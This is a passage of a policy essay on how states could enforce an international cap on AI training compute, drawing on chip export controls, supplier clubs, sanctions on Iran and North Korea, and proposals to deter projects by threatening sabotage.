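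An invented example shows how a ban like this changes the incentives. Suppose there are 20 countries, trade with each partner is worth 1 a year to a country, and obeying the treaty costs it 5 a year. A country benefits from the others' restraint just as much whether or not it joins, so we can leave that benefit out. Without a trade ban, a country gets 19 by staying out and 14 by joining, whatever the others do, so nobody joins.

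Now suppose that members trade only with members. If n of the other 19 countries have joined, a country gets n − 5 by joining and 19 − n by staying out, so joining is better once n is more than 12. If everyone else is in, a country that leaves loses all its trade to save 5, so the members never have to carry out their threat to stop trading with it. But a country that joined alone would be 24 worse off, so a treaty that starts with too few members will fail. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it.

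Scott Barrett, an economist who has written widely on environmental treaties, developed this argument. *Earth stewardship* summarises it as turning a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem with several stable outcomes, some of which everyone prefers. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) write that linking trade to a shared goal produces a coordination game "at best". Countries still have to get past the tipping point together.

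The cost of joining also matters. If it were 20 instead of 5, a country would do better to stay out even if all 19 others had joined. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes much of the Montreal Protocol's success to low costs and obvious benefits. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, people understood the risk of skin cancer, and for most countries the benefits exceeded the costs. Influential states had reason to act even without the others. Countries that cap compute would have no comparable substitute, so a ban on trade with outsiders would have to provide more of the incentive to join.

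Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that a treaty has to get countries to join, get them to comply, and require them to do enough to make a difference. In his view, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed on all three counts. The United States stayed out, Canada joined and then missed its target by a wide margin, and even full compliance would have let global emissions keep rising.

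The World Trade Organization is Barrett's example of enforcement that works. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel. A WTO panel ruled that the tariffs broke its rules, and an appeals panel agreed. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a state that had decided the previous presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. The WTO made the ruling, but the threat came from the injured party, which had a reason to carry it out.

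Barrett warns that powerful trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. Other governments may doubt that a country would carry out a ban that would badly damage the country itself, and they will resent a ban that looks like protectionism. The Montreal Protocol guards against this resentment by letting members trade with an outsider if a meeting of all the parties finds that it is obeying the limits and has submitted data to show it. National customs officers enforce the restrictions, but no single government decides which countries face them.

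### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to AI by proposing an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. The organization would agree on minimum standards with national regulators, then check whether each country had written them into law and could enforce them. Members would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries.

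One version of the standards would require a national licence to develop a model using more than a set amount of training compute, such as 10^24 FLOP, or to run a data centre with more than a set number of AI chips, such as 1,000. Data centre operators would account for every chip they bought and report customers who were training frontier models. The organisation could also keep a register of chips, although the proposal doesn't depend on one.

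The model comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits national aviation authorities and publishes how well they meet its standards, but it can't ground an aeroplane. The American aviation regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if it finds the country's oversight inadequate. So a country that wants its airlines to fly to the biggest markets has to meet at least some of the standards.

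Trager and colleagues would also require a country to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified, to keep governments from leaving the punishment to others. Enforcement would then be automatic, and avoiding it would take a collective effort. However, the departure of one or two large markets could lead others to leave.

This arrangement centralises the judging and leaves inspections and punishment to states. Companies would deal with their own regulators, which would reduce the risk of leaking secrets. But, as in a network of regulators, much of the evidence would come from governments that might be cheating. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its military or intelligence services, where a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden project. Trager and colleagues also acknowledge that software is hard to control, since customs officers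 can turn back physical goods such as refrigerators more easily than a service delivered over the internet.

They doubt that the great powers' interests are aligned enough for the organisation to sit inside the UN. The five permanent members of the Security Council all wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, but on AI each might use the organisation to learn about its rivals' best companies.

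### Informal supplier clubs

Governments that export dangerous goods have often coordinated through clubs, without a treaty. Trager and colleagues mention the clubs' "no undercut" policy, under which members try not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Three of these clubs differ in ways that matter for chips.

| Club | What members do | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (founded in the mid-1970s, 48 countries) | Refuse nuclear exports to buyers that don't meet common conditions | India, Pakistan, Israel |
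| Wassenaar Arrangement (1996, 42 countries) | Agree lists of weapons and sensitive technology, then each decides its own exports | China |
| Proliferation Security Initiative (2003, more than 100 countries) | Stop and search shipments linked to weapons of mass destruction, under their own laws | China, India |

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the closest precedent for enforcing a compute cap. Its founders formed it in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Since 1992, members have generally refused to sell reactors or fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless it accepts IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Suppliers use their market power to get countries to admit IAEA inspectors, then use the inspectors' findings to decide which countries to trust.

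The group makes decisions by consensus and can't punish its members. In 2008 it exempted India after heavy American pressure, although India had never accepted the condition. China joined in 2004 and kept building reactors in Pakistan, arguing that earlier contracts covered some of them. A buyer may reasonably conclude from these cases that the rules depend on whether it has a powerful member's support.

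The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War committee in which any Western ally could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc. Its members gave up that veto and admitted Russia, which can block changes to the lists of controlled exports. By 2024 the United States and several allies were adopting matching controls on chipmaking equipment outside the arrangement.

The Proliferation Security Initiative has no secretariat and gives its members no new legal powers. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian officials, acting on good intelligence, diverted a German-owned ship to Italy and found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme two months later. A few thousand AI chips can travel as ordinary air freight among millions of other electronic goods, so intercepting them would depend even more on tips.

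### American chip controls since 2022

The United States began the largest attempt to deny a country chips on 7 October 2022, when it required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted alone at first, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking equipment the next year. The US rules have changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
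| October 2022 | Controls on advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| October 2023 | Wider controls, covering slower chips that Nvidia had designed to stay under the limit |
| December 2024 | Controls on high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | Extra checks by chip factories, and a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Block on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for China under the 2023 rules |
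| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the worldwide system |
| July and August 2025 | Permission to sell the H20 again, for a share of the revenue |
| November 2025 | One-year suspension of a rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms |
| January 2026 | Possible licences for the much faster H200 |
| November 2026 | Controls on renting chips to Chinese companies, and licences for five more countries |

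After the first export controls, Nvidia made versions of its chips that exchanged data slowly enough to stay legal to export. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of these chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales. Regulators under a compute cap would face the same problem, because manufacturers have an incentive to design products just below any technical limit.

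Among the January 2025 changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging firms, which are chokepoints in the trade, more responsibility for checking their customers. TSMC had made processors for another Chinese firm, and these later turned up in chips from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, which was under an American ban.

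The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, was the closest Washington came to making supply conditional. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, buyers and destinations that accepted certain safety and security measures would have received advanced American models and large clusters of chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule 18 months later, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the American law firm Morrison Foerster.

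In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the United States would refuse licences to export H200 chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. Exporters must certify that there are enough of these chips in the United States, that making them for China won't take factory capacity from American customers, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance. These conditions protect American supply and security, but none of them limits how much computing a buyer may use to train a model.

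China has leverage too, because it refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on them. In the truce that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended its rule on companies owned by blacklisted firms until 9 November 2026, and China suspended most of its new controls.

### Smuggled and rented chips

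Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Nobody has established how many chips smugglers have brought into China. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand had entered the year before, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If a single project had 140,000 chips of the 2022 generation, it could perform a 10^26-operation run about every 20 days. With 10,000, it would need most of a year. So smuggling on this scale might not close the gap with American companies, but it could easily supply enough chips to exceed a cap on compute.

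The case that brought Huang to the Senate concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) recounts reporting that a new Singapore entity took over Megaspeed's ownership in November 2023, three weeks after Washington had banned sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. The Chinese company Alibaba then promised to be a major customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and used the money to buy chips, for which it needed no American licence.

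Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other companies kept supplying it. One of them may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. Sellers can supply Aivres without a licence because the controls don't cover Chinese firms inside the United States. Huang said he hadn't known that Megaspeed was diverting chips. McGuire sees at least a massive compliance failure at Nvidia and a warning about leaving enforcement to private companies. Banks apply the Financial Action Task Force's rules because they fear fines, but Nvidia's incentive was to sell. In 2025 the export control bureau had one officer covering South-East Asia and Australia.

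Location checks could show where chips had gone. In 2025 members of Congress proposed requiring them in exported chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which the company denied. By December Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. Location reports sent to the US government would be useful for a limit shared with China only if both countries controlled who received them.

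Instead of smuggling chips, Chinese companies could legally rent them in other countries. The rule of November 2026 restricts this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing it. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, even through a foreign subsidiary. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is an American company.

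The threshold for rentals is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At 40 percent of full speed, they could perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days. That is about a fortieth of a 10^26 cap, but above the strictest cap researchers have proposed. The rule counts data centres together if their operators link them to work as one.

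This is quite close to a compute cap, but one government writes it and it applies only to some countries' companies. It shows that regulators can define a limit in terms of connected computing power and make cloud companies apply it.

### Chips made in China

The controls slow Chinese developers, but they also give China a reason to build its own supply chain. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes processors for Huawei without EUV machines. It uses ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines and prints each layer several times, which is slower and produces more defects. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. An American official estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia makes. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory was one obstacle.

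Even that output would matter under a low cap. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has nearly three times the computing power needed to break a 10^26 cap in 100 days. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, so many of the chips there were probably made in China.

The chokepoint at ASML may not last either. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese engineers, including former ASML employees, had built a prototype EUV machine that could generate EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips. People involved thought 2030 was a realistic date for working chips. Meanwhile, Congress may tighten controls on ASML's older technology. McGuire expects it to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced deep ultraviolet type.

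A state can therefore use the chip trade to enforce a compute limit only for a time. Using the trade for other purposes shortens that time, because every cutoff prompts the target to prepare for the next one.

### The order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an American export control decision. Asked by parliament about a cutoff for people who weren't American citizens, Aerdts (2026), a Dutch junior economics minister, replied on 31 August that all users had lost access. Washington hadn't told the Dutch government in advance, and Aerdts confirmed that Europeans had no say in the decision and no means of appeal.

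The United States had lifted the restrictions by the time Aerdts answered. The minister thought the effect on Dutch companies would be limited because good alternatives remained, but acknowledged that no European company had a comparable model. The government wanted to work with EU partners and like-minded "middle powers" to secure access, and to build Europe's own capacity. France and Germany were already planning a public-private organisation to develop frontier models, and the Netherlands had expressed provisional interest. One question was how the Netherlands could follow ASML's example and develop more technology that others depend on, to make a cutoff less likely.

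The order is good evidence that the American government can quickly stop its own leading developers, as a compute cap would require. But Washington used this power under its own export law and lifted the restrictions when it chose. Its allies responded by looking for independence, and if they achieve it, the United States will have less leverage to enforce a limit later.

### Can the suppliers bind themselves?

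The most serious objection to relying on chokepoints is that they would enforce a cap only on the customers, since nobody can deny chips to the chokepoints' holders. American policy has given other countries good reason to see such a cap as one-sided. The Senate hearing at which Huang testified was called "Protecting America's AI Advantage" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Morrison Foerster describes the controls as part of a struggle between the United States and China for economic and military power.

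Using denial for advantage also weakens it as a deterrent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a threat to cut off a violator's supplies lowered the discount factor needed for compliance from 0.5 to 0.25. The cutoff cost the violator 4 per period. Suppose that a state suffers the cutoff whether or not it complies. Its payoffs for cheating, mutual restraint and mutual building fall from 5, 3 and 1 to 1, −1 and −3, and the condition becomes

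d ≥ (1 − (−1))/(1 − (−3)) = 0.5.

The threat of losing access to the best chips no longer deters China from breaking a compute limit, because China won't get those chips even if it complies.

American companies depend on Taiwanese factories, Dutch machines and Korean memory, so those governments could in principle refuse to supply the United States if it broke a cap. But Taiwan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and the Netherlands refused to let ASML sell EUV machines to China after American pressure. China's control of rare earths is a more plausible check, because China doesn't need Washington's goodwill to use it and has already used it to win a concession. But rare earths have so many uses that a cutoff would do wide damage, and the two governments would probably bargain over it along with tariffs and many other issues.

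The reply to the objection is to make chip supply part of the agreement. Countries that accepted the cap and its inspections would have the right to buy chips up to an agreed amount, and would lose it only if they broke the agreement. This would restore the difference between 0.25 and 0.5. It would also lower the cost of joining, as in the 20-country example, and give countries less reason to spend heavily on a separate supply chain.

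Nuclear fuel offers a precedent for guaranteeing supply. The IAEA has stored its own reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan since 2019. A country that has met its safeguards commitments can buy from it if something other than a commercial dispute interrupts its normal supply. The reserve exists so that countries don't need their own enrichment plants. Chips would be harder to stockpile because they lose much of their value within a few years, so a guarantee would have to be a claim on new production. TSMC and the memory makers could reserve a share of their output for members, and several governments could promise to make up any shortfall.

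A promise from Washington alone would be hard to believe after the policy reversals since 2022. Congress could make the promise more credible by writing a supply guarantee into law, though nothing suggests that it wants to. McGuire expects it to pass a law restricting supply, the AI Overwatch Act, which would keep Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, from China for at least 18 months whatever the president wanted. The bargain would require the United States to sell its rival the chips it has spent four years withholding and to limit its own companies' compute too.

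In return for a supply guarantee, China would have to let inspectors into its chip factories, and they would need access to Taiwanese ones too. Otherwise SMIC and Huawei could keep making chips that nobody counted, and the guarantee would be a poor deal for everyone else. No foreign government can get inspectors into Chinese factories through export controls, so Beijing would have to agree to it.

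## Who decides that a limit has been broken, and who punishes the violator?

A country that is penalized, for example by losing its chip supply, will ask who decided that it had broken the rules. The strongest inspectorates have mostly found and judged violations without punishing them. If the IAEA's Board finds a state in breach, it can withhold technical help or suspend the state's membership rights, but it has to turn to the UN Security Council for heavier penalties. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021 over its chemical attacks. By then, the United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian military sites without permission from any international body.

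Governments did the punishing in all five cases below, whoever did the judging.

| Violation | Who found the facts | Who judged them | Who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's secret nuclear work | Iranian exiles, then IAEA inspectors | The IAEA's Board | Governments, partly on Security Council orders |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | IAEA inspectors and American satellites | The IAEA's Board | Governments, on Council orders, after a bomb test |
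| Syria's chemical attacks | OPCW and UN investigators | The same investigators | The United States, Britain and France |
| The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk | American satellites | Nobody | The United States, by refusing a new treaty |
| American steel tariffs | The exporters they hurt | World Trade Organization panels | The European Union, by threatening its own tariffs |

### Iran, from discovery to sanctions

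In August 2002 Iranian exiles revealed two secret nuclear sites. Inspectors visited, and by June 2003 the IAEA had reported that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities. The IAEA's Board could have found Iran in breach then, but it waited 27 months while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran over suspending enrichment. On 24 September 2005, after Iran had restarted part of the programme, the Board found it in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 members abstaining, including Russia and China. Much of the evidence was two years old, but the members had become more willing to act on it.

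The Security Council needs nine votes out of 15 to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. On 23 December, 15 months after the Board's finding, the Council voted unanimously for the first sanctions, which banned sales of enrichment and missile equipment and froze the assets of ten organisations and 12 people. Russia agreed only after the drafters exempted reactors like the one it was building at Bushehr.

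Iran had a single working cascade of 164 centrifuges in early 2006 and about 19,000 centrifuges in 2013. The Council had added sanctions in 2007, 2008 and 2010, but the heaviest penalties came from a coalition that went beyond what the Council had ordered. In 2012 the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil, and the United States threatened to shut out foreign banks that handled payments for it. Iran's oil exports fell by more than half. Iran accepted temporary limits in November 2013 and longer ones in a nuclear deal in July 2015. Sanctions probably helped to bring about those limits, but the limits came more than a decade after the secret sites were discovered.

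### North Korea's withdrawal

A state may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA had asked to inspect its suspected waste sites, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and that only one day's notice remained. The IAEA's Board reported this to the Security Council in February. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first bomb test, largely because China had opposed them.

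Later sanctions were far harsher. In 2017 the Council banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, and the country's exports to China fell by nearly 90% the next year. North Korea kept building bombs and had about 50 by 2025, by SIPRI's estimate. By then it also had Russia's protection. It was supplying Russia with shells for the war in Ukraine, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that investigated breaches of the sanctions.

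An AI treaty that was easy to leave would offer little protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would require 12 months' notice of withdrawal. During that year the departing state would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and other countries could still use force against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a reason to expect this to be difficult. A government that wants to leave in order to build a forbidden system is unlikely to surrender its chips first, though its refusal would at least warn other countries.

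### Sanctions that return by default

The diplomats who negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran knew that Russia or China could veto new sanctions, so they agreed on a "snapback" mechanism that a veto could not block. The Security Council lifted its sanctions, but any participant in the deal could notify it of "significant non-performance". The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted. If it failed, the old sanctions returned (UN News, 2025), so a single permanent member could restore them by vetoing the resolution.

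Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 to start snapback, the return of earlier UN sanctions on Iran. On 19 September, a resolution that would have stopped it got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations record, so no veto was needed to block it. The text, reprinted by the Jewish Virtual Library, would have kept seven earlier resolutions terminated. A week later, Russia and China failed to win a delay. The sanctions returned on 27 September, 30 days after the notice.

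The procedure was fast partly because the Council never had to vote on whether Iran was in breach. The three European governments only had to notify it of what they believed to be a breach, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* presents the sanctions as following a determination. This gave the accusers the power of a judge, and it worked only because most members accepted their right to use it. When the United States tried to trigger snapback in August 2020, 13 of the other 14 members objected that it had left the deal two years earlier. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but hardly anyone applied them.

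The thirty days also don't include the time the accusers took to decide. Iran had exceeded the deal's limit on its uranium stock in July 2019, six years before the Europeans gave notice. They had hoped to save the deal, and using the threat would end the leverage it gave them. In 2025 they offered to extend their right to use snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. They said Iran had not engaged seriously.

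When the sanctions returned, Iran moved to suspend its new inspection agreement with the IAEA. Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called the sanctions legally void. Snapback had bypassed the veto in the Security Council, but it couldn't make them apply the sanctions.

### Fifteen months or fifty days

A project needs about 100 days to break a cap of 10^26 FLOP with 29,000 chips of the 2022 generation, or about 50 days with 58,000.

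| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| From the IAEA Board's finding on Iran to the first UN sanctions, 2005–2006 | 455 |
| From the Board's report on North Korea's withdrawal to the first UN sanctions, 2003–2006 | About 1,340 |
| From notice to the return of UN sanctions on Iran, 2025 | 30 |
| Forbidden run on 29,000 chips | 100 |
| Forbidden run on 58,000 chips | 50 |

The first sanctions on Iran came 15 months after the verdict, and in that time the larger project could complete nine runs in a row. Snapback would also be too slow. Suppose inspectors visit every 30 days and the violator starts a run the day after they leave. They discover it on the run's 29th day, their governments give notice at once, and the sanctions arrive on day 59, nine days after the larger project has finished. The smaller project would still have 41 days to go, but sanctions wouldn't turn off its chips.

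Punishing a violator late can also undo less of the violation with AI than with uranium. Under the 2015 deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia, and inspectors could confirm that it had gone. A government that promised to delete a forbidden model could keep a copy of the weights on a few disks, and no inspector could prove that every copy had been deleted.

### Suspending first and arguing later

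To enforce limits faster, states would have to agree in advance on much of what they would otherwise argue about after a violation, such as what counts as evidence. A treaty might treat a certain number of missing chips as a violation, or a refusal to admit inspectors within a day. Without the rule on inspectors, a state with a large data centre could finish a training run while diplomats discussed the terms of a visit.

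Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, an accused state would have to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then called for an inspection, the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The whole process would take about six days if the Council agreed immediately. A technical body could order a pause in any approved run that showed worrying signs, and could tighten the compute cap at once in an emergency. The tighter cap would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

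With automatic triggers, governments would not have to accuse one another, but the triggers will produce false alarms, so the first response to an alarm has to be mild. The day-long power test described earlier gave false alarms in 0.1 percent of simulated cases. If verifiers ran it every day at 500 data centres, they would get about 180 false alarms a year. Governments would not accept automatic sanctions with that many false alarms, but they might accept a two-day pause and a site visit. Each site would then lose, on average, less than a day of work a year to false alarms.

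The quickest enforcement would happen inside the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish proactive enforcement, which they compare to withholding tax from wages, from reactive enforcement, which is like collecting unpaid tax later. With the renewable chip licences described earlier, nobody has to vote for a punishment, because a chip stops by default unless its licence is renewed. Snapback reverses the default in the same way, but stopping a chip has an immediate physical effect. This is dangerous because the same chips may run a country's banks and hospitals. If any one government could block the licensing body, it could shut down another country's data centres during an unrelated quarrel.

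### Enforcement without a judge

States can also retaliate in kind. After Russia suspended its participation in the New START treaty in 2023, the United States stopped telling Russia about the movements of US missiles and launchers, though both sides said they would keep to the limits on warheads. This response was proportionate and needed nobody's approval, but it only deprived Russia of information and didn't bring the inspections back. If a state broke a compute cap, another state retaliating in kind would have to do a forbidden training run of its own.

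The victim of a violation may also leave the treaty, as the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. Leaving frees the victim from a limit that the other side was breaking, but it also frees the violator from that limit.

A coalition of willing states can impose heavier penalties. On 25 February 2022, the day after it invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. Within days, the United States, the European Union and their allies had frozen about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. They acted much faster than the Council had with Iran, and their target was a permanent member. But Russia kept fighting, and its economy shrank only slightly in 2022 and grew the next year, partly because China and India bought its oil.

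### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Coalition sanctions punish a violator without stopping its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterring dangerous projects by threatening to wreck them. They expect that any state seeking dominance through AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Attackers would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and finally to wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a similar arrangement may arise without anyone's agreement.

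In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a state which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage may not deter it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) quote the passage in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. In the earlier example of a permanent advantage, winning was worth 10 per period, restraint 3 and a failed attempt 1, so a very patient state would hold back if its chance of success was below about 22 percent. If sabotage destroyed only the project and left the state with 2.5, that threshold would fall to about 7 percent, so saboteurs would have to be almost certain of succeeding to deter it.

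Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can be useful even if the rival keeps racing. The rival would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. It might also avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it ignored every warning, other states would at least know its intentions.

The saboteurs would also need to know when to attack. Hendrycks and his colleagues' clearest red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this line comes too late and is too hard to detect, because developers can hand over their research to AI gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence has worked without exact red lines. For example, no one knows precisely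 how large a cyberattack on the American power grid would provoke nuclear retaliation, and no one has tested that threshold.

MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. It estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy and move to another building. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are more fragile, because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily and states could block chip supplies for months or years. Both could be right about different projects, since a missile could stop a run that needed one enormous site but probably not one spread over six.

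Wildeford and Delaney are more worried about what the sabotaged country would do next. They point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left room for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer risking American dominance to attacking an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja say that their policy doesn't depend on retaliation, and that the danger of escalation comes from the race itself. They compare sabotage to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States and China, had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

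The two sides agree more about verification than about sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections and agreed limits to develop out of deterrence. MIRI would draw the red line earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, because outsiders can monitor these activities more easily. It also points out that the original plan is circular, because states would threaten attacks to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to attack.

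Other researchers at RAND would rather make winning the race less valuable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. If resilience cut the value of winning from 10 to 4 in the example, a violator left with 1 after a failed attempt would need a better than 67 percent chance of success to expect a gain from breaking the limit. This could reduce the need for punishment, though nobody has shown how to make a country resilient against superintelligence.

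### What bombing did to verification in Iran

Israel began bombing Iran in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach, but neither the Board nor the Security Council had authorised force. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). The Pentagon estimated in July 2025 that the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by one to two years.

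The bombing therefore enforced a limit on enrichment, at least for a time. It also ended verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that the IAEA had lost track of the stock for a year and a half. Iran would probably need longer to make a bomb than before the strikes, but others might also take longer to notice that it was making one.

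Iran blames the lost inspections on the attacks, which resumed in the war of 2026. That October, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). By November the IAEA was asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards inspections (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

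Earlier attacks had mixed results. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied the Iraqi programme, concluded that the attack led Iraq to start a secret and much more determined effort to build a bomb. Iraq still had scientists who could continue elsewhere. When Israel destroyed a reactor in eastern Syria in 2007, Syria did not rebuild it. Syria had relied on that one building and couldn't easily replace it. The IAEA's Board found Syria in breach over the reactor in June 2011, almost four years after the bombing.

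A data centre resembles both. It is one expensive building, but the engineers and copies of the weights may survive an attack on it. A government expecting more attacks would also have good reason to move its remaining chips to small undeclared sites, which are hard to find by satellite. Bombing a declared data centre might stop one run but make the next much harder to detect.

### When the violator is a great power

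The Security Council cannot order sanctions against the United States or China, because either could veto them. Both have also rejected rulings by international judges. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken the law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States then vetoed a Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2016 an arbitration tribunal rejected China's broadest claims in the South China Sea. China, which had refused to take part, called the ruling null and void. Great powers can also disable a court. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, leaving it without enough judges to hear new cases from December 2019.

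Such rulings can still influence other governments. The United States adopted much of the South China Sea ruling as its own position in 2020, and several of China's neighbours have cited the ruling in their protests. A finding that an American or Chinese company had broken a compute cap could similarly help build a coalition for sanctions, especially among states that couldn't check the evidence themselves. But the coalition would depend on the other great power to apply most of the economic pressure.

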